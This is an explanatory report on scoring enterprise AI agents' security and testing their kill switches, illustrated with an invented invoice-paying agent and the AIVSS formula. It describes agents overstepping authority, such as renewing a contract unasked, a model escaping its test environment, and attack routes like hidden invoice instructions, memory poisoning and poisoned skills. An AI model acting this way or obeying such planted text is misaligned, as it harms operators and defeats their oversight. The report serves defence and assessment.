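# Security scoring and kill-switch readiness for AI agents in companies

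## Enterprise agents, security scores and kill switches

An enterprise agent is software in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools to reach a company's goal. It may answer customers, change code or pay bills. It has credentials for the company's systems, and nobody approves each step in advance. The operator is the company that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. The developer is the company that made the language model, usually a different firm.

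Assessing an enterprise agent means finding out how much harm it could do and whether its operator could stop it. A security score is a number or grade that summarises how exposed an agent is and how much harm it could do. A kill switch is any control for stopping a running agent, whether used by an authorised person or triggered by an automatic rule. Most of the difficulty lies in determining whether the switch would stop the agent quickly and permanently.

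The subject became pressing in 2026 because companies were building agents into mission-critical systems, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) noted on 1 May when it released guidance with five partner agencies. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its internal models had escaped a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill two days later.

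### How an agent runs

An agent framework, which some vendors call a harness, is the program around the model that calls it, runs the tools it selects and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this program works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says that every agent is built around the same cycle.

A run begins with a goal, such as an instruction to process the day's invoices. The framework puts the goal into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is a single request to another system, such as a database query or a payment instruction. The framework executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.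 A single instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text, and other systems change only when the framework acts on that text, so an operator can stop an agent without touching the model. The purpose of a stop is to prevent further effects. An effect is a change in an outside system that the agent cannot undo on its own, such as a sent email or a released payment. Ending the loop does not recall a payment instruction that the framework has already sent.

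When an agent calls a tool, the mailbox or database it is trying to reach accepts the request because it includes a credential, such as a key or token. A token stays valid until it expires or someone withdraws it, even if the agent's loop has stopped. Withdrawing a credential or permission early is called revocation. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived tokens, each limited to a particular task and resource, and to keep longer-lived credentials out of the text that the model reads.

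In the simplest case, an agent's memory is its prompt. Codex resends the whole history with each model call, and the framework replaces that history with a shorter version when it exceeds a set length. Other agents also keep notes in a store that outlasts the run. An instruction planted in that store can influence later tasks, which OpenAI lists as memory poisoning. A restarted agent may also resume work that its operator had meant to end.

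In delegation, the main agent hands part of its task and authority to a sub-agent. The sub-agent runs its own loop of model calls and tool calls, often with separate credentials, so ending the main agent's loop does not necessarily end the sub-agent's.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company uses AI agents to check and pay suppliers' invoices. The main agent reads invoices from a mailbox, compares them with purchase orders and passes work to two sub-agents. The records sub-agent edits supplier records, including suppliers' bank details, and the payments sub-agent releases payments. Together the three agents make 20 tool calls a minute, and no person approves the individual steps.

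| Part | Tools | Credentials | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Invoice mailbox, purchase-order lookup | Mailbox token, read access to the finance system | Sends emails to suppliers |
| Records sub-agent | Supplier database | Write access to supplier records | Names, addresses, bank details |
| Payments sub-agent | Payment system | Permission to release payments | Moves money out of the company |

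The company is invented, but products on the market can already process invoices and trigger payments. The agent described in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* monitors a mailbox, extracts invoice data, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice, but does not make payments. A human supervisor reviews its work, and any supplier record it creates stays blocked until a person unblocks it, though Microsoft intends to make some of the human steps optional eventually. SAP offers an accounts-payable assistant that directs specialised agents, including one that takes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. Combining the two products and removing the supervisor would produce an agent close to the one in the table.

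Anyone who can email the invoice mailbox can send text to this agent's model. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details and the model follows it, the outcome at first is only an edited record, which the agent could still change back. The effect may come a few seconds later, when the payments sub-agent sends money to the new account.

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The agent's permissions may cover both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal is a new contract, which the company never authorised the agent to sign. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case, but an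 agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and pay for it.

### Six places to cut an agent off

Several systems lie between the model's output and a payment, and the operator can break the chain at any of them that it controls.

- At the agent framework, the operator ends the loop, so that no further model call or tool call starts.
- At a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent through which its tool calls or model calls must pass, the operator blocks the agent's traffic, as with the toggle in MintMCP's *Operational controls* that rejects every tool call an organisation routes through it.
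- At the credentials, the operator revokes the agent's keys and tokens or, as with the manual switch from the identity company Okta, prevents the agent from obtaining new ones.
- At the host process, the operator terminates the program on the machine where it runs, a step that the security company CrowdStrike still had on its list of planned additions when it launched its own switch, according to DQChannels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*.
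- On the network, the operator isolates that machine, so that the agent's requests no longer reach other systems.
- At model access, the operator blocks the agent's calls to the language model, which leaves the loop without a next step.

OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations, because ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. After an operator ends the accounts-payable agent's main loop, a payments sub-agent may still be working with its own token.

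### Score, switch and readiness

People who discuss agent security often treat three questions as one: how risky the agent is, whether there is a control that can stop it, and whether anyone has shown that the control works. These questions need separate answers because the evidence for each is different.

A security score measures risk. OpenAI names quantities that a score has to capture, though it does not propose a number. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems and actions available to it, along with the outside addresses to which it can send something. Its effective blast radius is the damage it could still do with every control working. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In the accounts-payable case, if the payment system refuses any payment above a set amount without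 a manager's approval, that amount caps each payment the agent can complete alone. The limit does not restrict the number of such payments, which depends on how long the agent runs before someone stops it.

An operator might therefore want to count a kill switch among the controls that reduce an agent's blast radius. That is reasonable only if someone has seen the switch work on that agent. A stop button listed in a vendor's brochure is not enough to justify a lower score.

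Vendors and researchers use "kill switch" for quite different things, so whether one exists is not a simple yes-or-no question. The feature in ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) detects triggers that repeatedly launch an agent against the same record, and its stated purpose is to avoid needless charges. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* includes rollback mechanisms, which restore files or databases to an earlier state, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when it crosses a spending or rate limit. The security vendor Straiker usefully distinguishes a guardrail, which blocks one prompt or action, from a kill switch, which stops the agent from continuing to act. By that test, a control that refuses one suspicious payment is a guardrail, because the agent can still try another.

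In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) base their definition of a kill switch on industrial emergency stops, where the ability to halt a process lies outside the process. This is the right standard for a company's kill switch. But the switches they test are weaker, because they are pieces of text placed in web pages and halt an agent only if its model reads the text and complies. Cutting a network connection or revoking a payment credential does not depend on the model's compliance.

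Kill-switch readiness has no standard definition. A usable, testable definition is the demonstrated ability to stop a chosen agent within a stated time, prevent further effects and keep the agent stopped. A switch that can only shut down every agent at once does not meet this definition, and neither does killing a process that a scheduler restarts a minute later. Demonstrating the ability requires a shutdown test, a planned exercise in which the operator stops a running agent and measures what happens. OpenAI likewise tells companies to run response drills before they give an agent broad autonomy.

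The two most important measurements from a kill-switch test are halt time and the number of late effects. Halt time is the time from the stop command to the agent's last effect. At 20 tool calls a minute, an agent can make up to 20 more calls if the halt time is one minute and up to 100 if it is five minutes, and any of those calls might be a payment. A late effect is one that occurs after the operator has been told that the agent has stopped. A count of late effects understates their seriousness, because by then the people in charge have turned to cleaning up and may no longer be watching the payment system.

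Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, objects that all this concerns the easier half of the problem. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," he says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He considers it harder to know in time which agent to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a procedure at OpenAI under which responders to an alarm must pause activity unless they identify it as false within 30 minutes. If the accounts-payable company adopted the same rule and took the full 30 minutes, its agent could make 600 tool calls before anyone gave the stop command, compared with 20 during a one-minute halt, which supports his point. Readiness as defined above is measured from the stop command, so it doesn't cover detection. It is still worth measuring separately, because quick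 detection is of little use if the stop command fails.

### Stopping an agent and shutting down a model

Much of the public argument about AI kill switches is about a developer shutting down a model for everyone who uses it, perhaps on a government's orders. IT Brew raises the question of who gets to shut off AI inside business software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Either may be able to, but they would be stopping different things. The operator of the accounts-payable agent wants to halt that one agent and keep its other software running. A developer that withdraws a model stops every agent that depends on it, in every company at once, including agents that are working properly.

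On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 after about two weeks, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

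An accounts-payable agent built on Fable 5 would have lost its model that evening, perhaps halfway through an invoice. Its credentials would have stayed valid, and any payment instruction already sent would have gone ahead. The agent might also have resumed work on another model. Codex, for example, lets its user choose which compatible model service it calls, and a company can set up a framework to switch to a second model when the usual one fails. With several shutdown bills before Congress, the research firm Gartner urges companies in *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* to prepare for such a switch. The advice is sensible for keeping invoices moving, but a company that follows it can no longer count on the loss of a model to stop a misbehaving agent. It also has to cut off access to the substitute.

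The division between operator and developer is less clear when a provider runs the agent framework on its own servers and the company subscribes to it. The operator's stop command then passes through the provider's controls, and the company may have no access to the host process. However, OpenAI points out that a connector or gateway run by the customer remains the customer's even when a remote agent sends the request. If the accounts-payable company runs its own payment gateway, it can refuse the agent's payments there without waiting for the provider.

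## How enterprise tools inspect and score an agent

An assessment starts with finding the agents, because a company can't put a gateway in front of an agent's payments if it doesn't know the agent exists. Commercial tools then record what each agent can reach, check its settings, run test attacks on it, monitor it in use and combine the findings into a score. Most public information about these tools comes from their vendors. A vendor's claim that its product finds every agent is unverified until someone outside the company has tested it.

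### Finding agents and recording what they can reach

Registered agents are easy to inventory. According to Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026), the inventory in Agent 365, the company's product for managing agents, covers agents built on Microsoft's AI platforms, agents from its partners and agents that someone has registered through an API. An agent that a finance analyst built on another platform with her own API key, and never registered, would probably be missing.

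Vendors call such unapproved tools shadow AI and look for them in several places. When Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026, Microsoft announced a preview feature that uses its security product Defender and its device-management product Intune to discover agents in the cloud and on local machines. *Control statuses*, by the security vendor NeuralTrust, describes a discovery script that runs on employees' devices and a browser extension that watches for AI services. Palo Alto Networks makes the broadest claim, that its AI security product Prisma AIRS identifies agents in cloud environments, on hosted business platforms and on local devices where traditional tools miss them (Help Net Security, *Palo Alto Networks’ Prisma AIRS 3.0 closes visibility gaps*).

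Each method can miss agents. A script on managed devices finds nothing on a private laptop, and the scans in Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Recommendations* cover only the agent platforms the customer has connected. A company can check its inventory against the credentials its own systems have issued. If a key has been used to release payments but belongs to no listed agent, the inventory is incomplete. In the accounts-payable case, a list that shows only the main agent would leave out the payments sub-agent, which moves the money.

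TechIntelPro's *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026) reproduces a press release from Trust3 AI, a data-governance vendor, about a Fortune 500 financial institution that had skipped this step. The institution had more than 300 agents in fraud detection, lending and credit risk. During a regulatory audit, its own teams found that the agents had been keeping Social Security numbers, home addresses and full transaction histories. The agents had no access controls, no assigned owner and no audit trail. Trust3 AI does not name the institution and uses the story to advertise its product, so the story is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

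Once the company has found an agent, it needs a record of what the agent can do. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Your SaaS and Data in the Age of AI Agents* lists fields for this record, including the datasets an agent can access, the outside tools it may call and the employee responsible for its actions. The record should also include the agent's credentials, because the company can't revoke keys it hasn't listed. Naming a responsible employee matters when someone has to decide urgently, perhaps overnight, whether halting the agent will hold up the next day's supplier payments.

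Some of the riskiest access is indirect. According to Palo Alto Networks' *SaaS Agent Security*, the company's tool can detect agents that let people reach systems they have no permission to open. For instance, a clerk who cannot open the supplier database might get a bank record changed by writing to an invoice mailbox that an agent handles. The tool also looks for inactive agents that still have active permissions, which a company can switch off with little disruption.

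### Checking the settings

A posture check compares an agent's configuration with a set of rules, without running the agent. Microsoft says that Defender finds misconfigured agents and maps the paths an attacker could take from an agent to a critical system. Feedbagel's *Microsoft’s Hidden AI Security Goldmine*, an aggregator's summary and therefore a weak source, lists Defender's checks as covering authentication, sharing, web requests, credentials written into the agent's configuration, and agents without an owner. Palo Alto Networks also flags agents that lack proper authentication or use outdated login methods.

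NeuralTrust is more open than most about how it weights its checks. It publishes 36 controls for agents, each with a weight between 1.0 and 2.5. The control for an agent's ability to operate a computer has the highest weight, 2.5, while the one for its model version has 2.0 and the one for chains of connected agents has 1.0. Categories, such as supply chain and sensitive data, have a separate set of weights. A failed control contributes 100% of its weight, a partial failure 50% and a pass nothing.

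For the accounts-payable agent, some of these weights look odd. A link to sub-agents counts for half as much as the model version, even though the payments sub-agent sends money out of the company. A separate control for critical functions, with a weight of 2.0, may cover the payment tool. An operator can raise this objection only because NeuralTrust has published the weights.

NeuralTrust also assigns 30% to a control when the data needed to check it are missing, usually because the scanner lacks a permission. It does not publish the formula for its overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more risk. If the formula is a weighted average, an agent whose settings are all unreadable would score 30, in the medium band, whatever the weights. If the scanner lost its access, an agent that had failed every check would then drop from 100 to 30, and one that had passed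 every check would rise from 0 to 30, though neither agent had changed. NeuralTrust warns that an unknown result means missing data, not an absence of risk, so it helps to check the share of unknown results before reading the score.

None of the 36 controls concerns whether the operator can stop the agent. A configuration check could at least record where the stop control is and when someone last tested it. Other vendors give credit for protections. For example, Astrix's *Don't Just Discover AI Agents, Understand Their Risk* describes rules that lower an agent's risk score when it has strong security controls, but an untested kill switch would not deserve that credit.

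### Testing the agent under attack

A posture check can show that the records sub-agent has permission to change bank details, but not whether a hidden instruction in an invoice would make it do so. To find that out, someone has to attack the agent, which is called red teaming.

Prisma AIRS can run a fixed library of attacks. It repeats each attack prompt several times because a model may refuse once and comply the next time, but it counts repeated successes of the same attack as one. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* gives a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the number and severity of successful attacks. The product can also use an agent to attack the target, starting with simple techniques and moving to more sophisticated ones. The score then depends on how many of its goals the attacking agent achieved, how many techniques it needed and how complex they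 were, according to the company's *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report*. The documentation lists these inputs but not their weights.

If a score counts an attack only once, however often it succeeds, a trick that works one time in ten weighs as much as one that works every time. This is reasonable for an agent with a public mailbox, since a fraudster can send ten invoices as easily as one. The testing tool Promptfoo takes the success rate into account, using a scoring method published in its *Risk Scoring*.

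The customer can overturn the verdict on an attack and recalculate the score. Automatic judges make mistakes, so customers need a way to correct them, but this also lets a team under pressure lower its own score. The downloadable report shows the original verdict, the corrected one, and who made the change and when. An auditor should ask for that report as well as the headline score. With the attack library, corrections also give the judge feedback for later scans of the same system, so a mistaken correction may affect the next result too.

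Palo Alto Networks rates memory poisoning separately, as high severity if the agent accepts false information, stores it and relies on it in a later session. For the accounts-payable agent, a test might plant a false note on Monday saying that a supplier has changed banks, then send a genuine invoice from that supplier on Friday. The test would need to continue until Friday because the note wouldn't affect any payments before then.

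Testers also need to check more than the agent's replies. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a weather agent that politely refuses an unrelated request while its execution trace records calls to tools it never declared. Red Hat's tool, AgentTrust, sets the entire trust score to zero after one undeclared tool call in any test. The rule is harsh for a good reason, since an average over 100 tests could hide one unauthorised payment among 99 clean runs. But it gives the same zero to an agent that looked up one extra table as to an agent that paid a stranger.

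### What AgentCanary measures

The most detailed public evidence on behavioural scores comes from *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Ant Group and three Chinese universities. They ran twelve models as agents through 496 tasks, each in an isolated environment with working tools and prepared material such as emails, web pages and virtual bank accounts. They recorded the agents' tool calls and what happened on the system, including changed files and network connections.

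In 181 tasks, the attack was an instruction hidden in outside content, and 39 of these involved financial work such as bank transfers and bill processing. Another 110 tasks used poisoned skills, which are add-on tools with malicious code, and 104 began with a contaminated memory. In 46 tasks, the user directly asked for something harmful. The remaining 55 had no attacker, only an ambiguous or risky request that the agent could mishandle.

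Li and colleagues give each run up to three scores. Outcome safety measures how far the agent avoided actual harm, security awareness measures whether it recognised the danger, and task utility measures whether it completed the legitimate work. Where all three apply, outcome safety makes up 60% of the total and the others 20% each. Direct malicious requests involve no legitimate work, so the split is 70% outcome safety and 30% security awareness. In tasks without an attacker, only outcome safety counts.

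Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the separate scores are useful. Against one standard wording of a hidden instruction it scored 96.1 for outcome safety, 13.2 for awareness and 88.3 for task utility:

0.6 × 96.1 + 0.2 × 13.2 + 0.2 × 88.3 = 78.0

The total looks respectable, but the agent mostly avoided harm without showing that it recognised the attack. Li and colleagues argue that such safety is brittle, because a small change in the attack could make the outcome unsafe. Their results support this only in part. When they switched to a wording that presents the hidden instruction as important, unsafe outcomes rose from 0.6% to 24.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, which had low awareness. But they also rose from 7.2% to 39.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest awareness score against the original wording, and only from 3.9% to 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had very low awareness. Awareness is worth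 reporting, but it did not reliably predict which agents would withstand a new wording.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 83.9, with unsafe outcomes in 12.9% of tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus followed at 69.7 and GPT-5.4 at 68.5. GLM-4.7-Flash came last with 37.9 and unsafe outcomes in 61.7% of tasks. The tasks were designed to cause trouble, so agents handling ordinary invoices would not necessarily fail at these rates. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may rank differently. Operators will probably find the differences between routes of attack more useful than the ranking.

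| Route of attack | Average unsafe outcomes, twelve models | What it could be in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in outside content | 9% | An invoice with hidden text about new bank details |
| Contaminated memory | 42% | A stored note that a supplier has changed banks |
| Direct attack spread over several sessions | 51% | A request that plants a payment rule, then a later one that triggers it |
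| Poisoned skill with its malicious code concealed | 62% | An invoice-reading add-on that copies credentials |

A company that tested its accounts-payable agent only with hidden text in invoices would have covered the attack route that did the least damage on average.

An agent's score also depends on its framework. Li and colleagues ran eight of the models on three frameworks, using the same tasks and judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 on OpenClaw and 71.7 on Hermes. DeepSeek's lower score on Hermes came partly from stricter tool permissions, which caused more of its runs to end incomplete. An operator therefore has to test the combination of model and framework it will use, rather than apply a model's score from a public table to its own agent.

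One weakness in the grading is that Claude Opus 4.6 graded every model on all three scores, including itself, and came first. Li and colleagues chose it after a small internal pilot in which its judgements were the most stable and the closest to people's. A model may still give higher scores to reasoning that resembles its own. This would affect the awareness score most, because that score depends on interpreting what an agent recognised. Outcome safety rests on firmer evidence because the judge also sees what changed on the system.

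The results do not suggest blanket favouritism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, came fifth, and GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 77.6 to 73.7 on the basic direct attacks. Li and colleagues repeated the benchmark four times for two models and found little variation, but consistent scores can still be biased. The large gaps in outcome safety are therefore more trustworthy than the winner's lead in awareness. A company that builds a similar test should have people grade a sample of the runs and a model from another developer regrade the rest.

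### Watching the agent at work and producing a score

A test covers the attacks that someone thought of, so vendors also monitor agents in use. On a discussion page that Emily_Perina (2026) set up on Microsoft's community site, a Microsoft commenter said that one of the company's tools compares an agent's responses, data access and sharing with policies and with the agent's normal behaviour, then combines these signals into a risk score and a risk level. A customer replied to ask whether this was documented anywhere.

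An accounts-payable agent may process far more invoices at the end of a month than in the middle, so a score based on normal behaviour could flag legitimate work. A score based on permitted activity can rise even when the agent is doing harm. The KavachOS trust score adds a point for every 100 allowed calls, up to 25 points. At 20 tool calls a minute, the agent could gain a point every five minutes while paying a fraudster, provided that its permissions covered the payments.

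The products differ in what they inspect and in how much of the scoring a customer can check.

| Product | What it inspects | What goes into the score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 and related tools | Agent inventory, misconfigurations, attack paths, activity | Activity compared with policies and normal behaviour | A customer was asking for documentation in May 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Agents on connected platforms, permissions, settings, response to attacks | For red teaming, successful attacks and their severity or difficulty | Documentation names inputs but no weights |
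| NeuralTrust | Settings of agents, models, datasets and devices | Result of each control | Public, without the formula that combines them |
| Trust3 AI Trustscore | Agents and the sensitive data they access | Security, safety, compliance and accountability | Proprietary |

A high score means danger at Palo Alto Networks and NeuralTrust, while a low Trustscore is the bad result at Trust3 AI. A 70 from one vendor also has no fixed relation to a 70 from another, so a company that feeds scores from several products into one alarm has to convert them first.

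Palo Alto Networks' red-teaming documentation, NeuralTrust's list of controls and Trust3 AI's press release cite no independent test of their scores. Trust3 AI (2026) describes its Trustscore as proprietary, so outsiders cannot recalculate it. *Binding agent intent and implementation with agentic data trust* (English, 2026), an analyst report on Trust3 AI, does not provide an independent test, because English wrote it for the company and also recommends the product in the company's press release.

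A buyer can run a modest test of the score without knowing the vendor's formula. The buyer can copy the accounts-payable agent into a test environment, give the copy a payment permission it does not need, and see whether the score gets worse. If the score doesn't get worse, it is missing something important about this agent.

### Stopping an agent when its score gets worse

If an agent's score updates while the agent runs, a company may want to connect the score to the kill switch, because an automatic rule could remove most of the wait for a human decision.

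Trust3 AI says that remediation is automatic when an agent's Trustscore falls below a threshold. It does not say whether remediation includes stopping a running agent, and it may not, since the company stresses enforcement before an agent goes into use. Palo Alto Networks says in its *SaaS Agent Security Overview* that its automated workflows can pause, deactivate or terminate risky agents. Neither vendor gives a false-alarm rate with these claims, and that rate largely determines whether customers can tolerate automatic stopping.

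Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and its stopping rule has a 1% chance per day of triggering falsely for each agent. Real misbehavior occurs once every 20 days across all 500 agents, and the rule catches 90% of these cases.

- False stops per day: 500 × 0.01 = 5
- Justified stops per day: 1/20 × 0.9 = 0.045
- Share of stops that are justified: 0.045 / 5.045 = 0.9%

Over 200 days, the company would have 1,000 false stops and nine justified ones, and would miss one case. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, yet fewer than 1% of stops would be justified. Better detection would hardly help, because a rule that caught all ten cases would still produce 1,000 false stops. For half of the stops to be justified, the false-trigger rate would have to fall to about 0.009% a day, or one false stop per agent every 30 years.

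A rule can be worth keeping even if few of its stops are justified. There are about 111 false stops for each justified one, so if a false stop costs $200 in staff time and late invoices, the company pays about $22,000 for each real case it catches. That is cheap if a misdirected payment would cost $500,000. The more serious problem may be that after a hundred false stops, the employee on duty is likely to restart the next agent without checking it, even if it was paying a fraudster.

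### Adding a confirming signal

The company can require a second sign of trouble before it stops an agent. For the accounts-payable agent, the payment system could check whether bank details were recently changed. Suppose such checks, each suited to its agent, confirm 90% of the real cases that the score catches and only 2% of the false alarms. Over 200 days, false stops then fall from 1,000 to 20, while justified stops fall from nine to about eight.

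| Stopping rule | False stops in 200 days | Justified stops | Missed cases | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Score and a check that confirms 2% of false alarms | 20 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Score and a check that confirms 50% of false alarms | 500 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.6% |

The improvement depends on the check and the score making errors for different reasons. If a large supplier merges with another, the agent's activity may look unusual and many bank details may change in the same week. Both signals then give a false alarm for the same reason, and the result moves towards the last row of the table. A check that uses the same activity log as the score may add very little.

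Confirmation also takes time. By default, ServiceNow's cost-control feature acts only after 25 records have each triggered the agent more than five times in a day and this pattern has lasted three consecutive days. Even then, it only sends warnings unless the customer has turned on enforcement. That delay may be acceptable for an unnecessary usage bill, but the accounts-payable agent could make 86,400 tool calls in three days.

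### Starting with a milder response

Alternatively, the company can take a less drastic step than a full stop as soon as the score falls, without waiting for the confirming check. For the accounts-payable agent, it could hold all payments for a person to review while the agent continues to read invoices and match them with purchase orders. If the company used similar holds for all 500 agents, it would still have about five false alarms a day. But if each review took ten minutes, they would add only about 50 minutes of work a day, and most of the agents' other work would continue. The company would use the confirming check only to decide whether to go on to a full stop.

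AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a design in which a score sets an agent's permissions. An agent scoring 91 to 100 has full access, and people review its work afterwards. At 71 to 90, it can still execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review. At 41 to 70, a human has to approve high-risk operations. The software reads the agent's current level at every invocation, so a demotion takes effect at the next one. To prevent constant switching at a boundary, an agent moves up only if its score stays five points above the bottom of the higher level for a full observation period, while demotion is immediate. Microsoft offers related access policies that take an agent's risk into account before granting access to a resource.

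A hold stops only the actions it covers. While payments wait for review, the main agent can still send emails and the records sub-agent can still change supplier records. If the main agent has begun to email confidential prices to outsiders, a hold on payments won't stop the emails, so the company needs a full stop. The company might therefore reserve automatic full stops for the few agents that could do serious damage before anyone reviewed a hold. If 20 of the 500 agents were in that group, the same 1% false-trigger rate would cause one false stop every five days instead of five every day.

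## Calculating an agent's risk score with published methods

A company that can't check a vendor's weights can calculate a score itself with a published method. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit security community, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates a single flaw in an agent. AgentRiskBOM rates one version of an agent, and TrustX ARC rates an agent in a company's planned use. OWASP also has a maturity model, which compares the type of agent a company runs with how well the company governs it.

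### How AIVSS builds a score

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. It then adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run queries on a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

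The current document is version 0.8, released on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). There was no sign of a version 1.0 by early October 2026, so the formula may still change.

An official calculator turns an assessor's eleven ratings into the CVSS base score. Five ratings describe how hard the attack is, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The other six describe harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the system that has the flaw and then in the systems beyond it. OWASP accepts only CVSS v4.0 scores because the previous version did not rate these two sets of harm separately. The separation matters for agents because a compromised agent can spread harm to every sub-agent and service it can reach.

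The assessor then rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy and its memory, as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The sum of these ratings goes into the formula:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift is a fraction of the difference between the base score and 10. It equals the full difference if all ten factors are at 1 and attackers are already using the flaw.

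The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because attacks on agents are often written in plain language, so an attacker can copy a demonstration without programming.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 if protections are absent or ineffective, which is the default. It is 0.83 if they are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks, and 0.67 if someone has validated them and they work consistently under real conditions. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place. Scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and scores below 4.0 are Low.

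### Scoring one flaw in the accounts-payable agent

Suppose a database administrator used the records sub-agent to repair supplier records, and the sub-agent kept the administrator's credential after the session ended. Any clerk with an ordinary account can now get the sub-agent to read, change or delete any supplier's record. Assume the payment system won't pay into a changed bank account until a person has confirmed the change, so the damage stays within the supplier database.

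OWASP works through a very similar flaw, and its CVSS ratings fit this one.

| CVSS rating | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The clerk reaches the agent over the network |
| Attack complexity | Low | An ordinary request is enough |
| Attack requirements | None | The sub-agent already holds the credential |
| Privileges required | Low | The clerk needs only a standard account |
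| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the supplier database | High for all three | The credential gives full control of the records |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems | None for all three | The payment system holds changed accounts for confirmation |

These ratings give a base score of 8.7. Without the payment system's check, the flaw would also harm that system, and the base score would be higher.

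The ten factors come next.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | The sub-agent changes live records without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can write, but only to one database |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Text in the prompt directly drives its tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a narrow set of business records |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | It may treat identical requests differently, with few safeguards |
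| Opacity | 0.5 | The company logs tool calls but can't see why the model chose them |
| Persistence | 1.0 | It keeps notes about suppliers between sessions |
| Identity | 0.5 | It acts under its own account and, because of the flaw, the administrator's |
| Multiple agents | 0.5 | It works with two known agents |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It can't change its own tools, prompts or code |

The factors add up to 6.5. With the default threat multiplier and no mitigation, the calculation is:

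- Gap: 10 − 8.7 = 1.3
- Uplift: 1.3 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.82
- AIVSS: (8.7 + 0.82) × 1.00 = 9.52, or 9.5 after rounding

The flaw is High under CVSS and Critical under AIVSS.

Another assessor could reasonably rate two of the factors higher. An administrator's credential might count as broad, high-authority access, which would raise the tools rating to 1.0. OWASP rated identity 1.0 in its example because the agent had inherited an administrator's identity. Raising both ratings by half a point brings the factor sum to 7.5 and the score to 9.6.

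The score is just as insensitive in the other direction. If the company required a person to approve everything the sub-agent did, its autonomy factor would fall from 1.0 to 0.0. That would be a major change in how the agent works, but the score would fall only from 9.5 to 9.4. Together, the ten factors can move this flaw's score only between 8.7 and 10.0.

The mitigation rating has a much larger effect.

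| Version of the calculation | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 6.5 | 1.00 | 9.5 | Critical |
| Tools and identity each half a point higher | 7.5 | 1.00 | 9.6 | Critical |
| A person approves every action | 5.5 | 1.00 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 6.5 | 0.83 | 7.9 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 6.5 | 0.67 | 6.4 | Medium |

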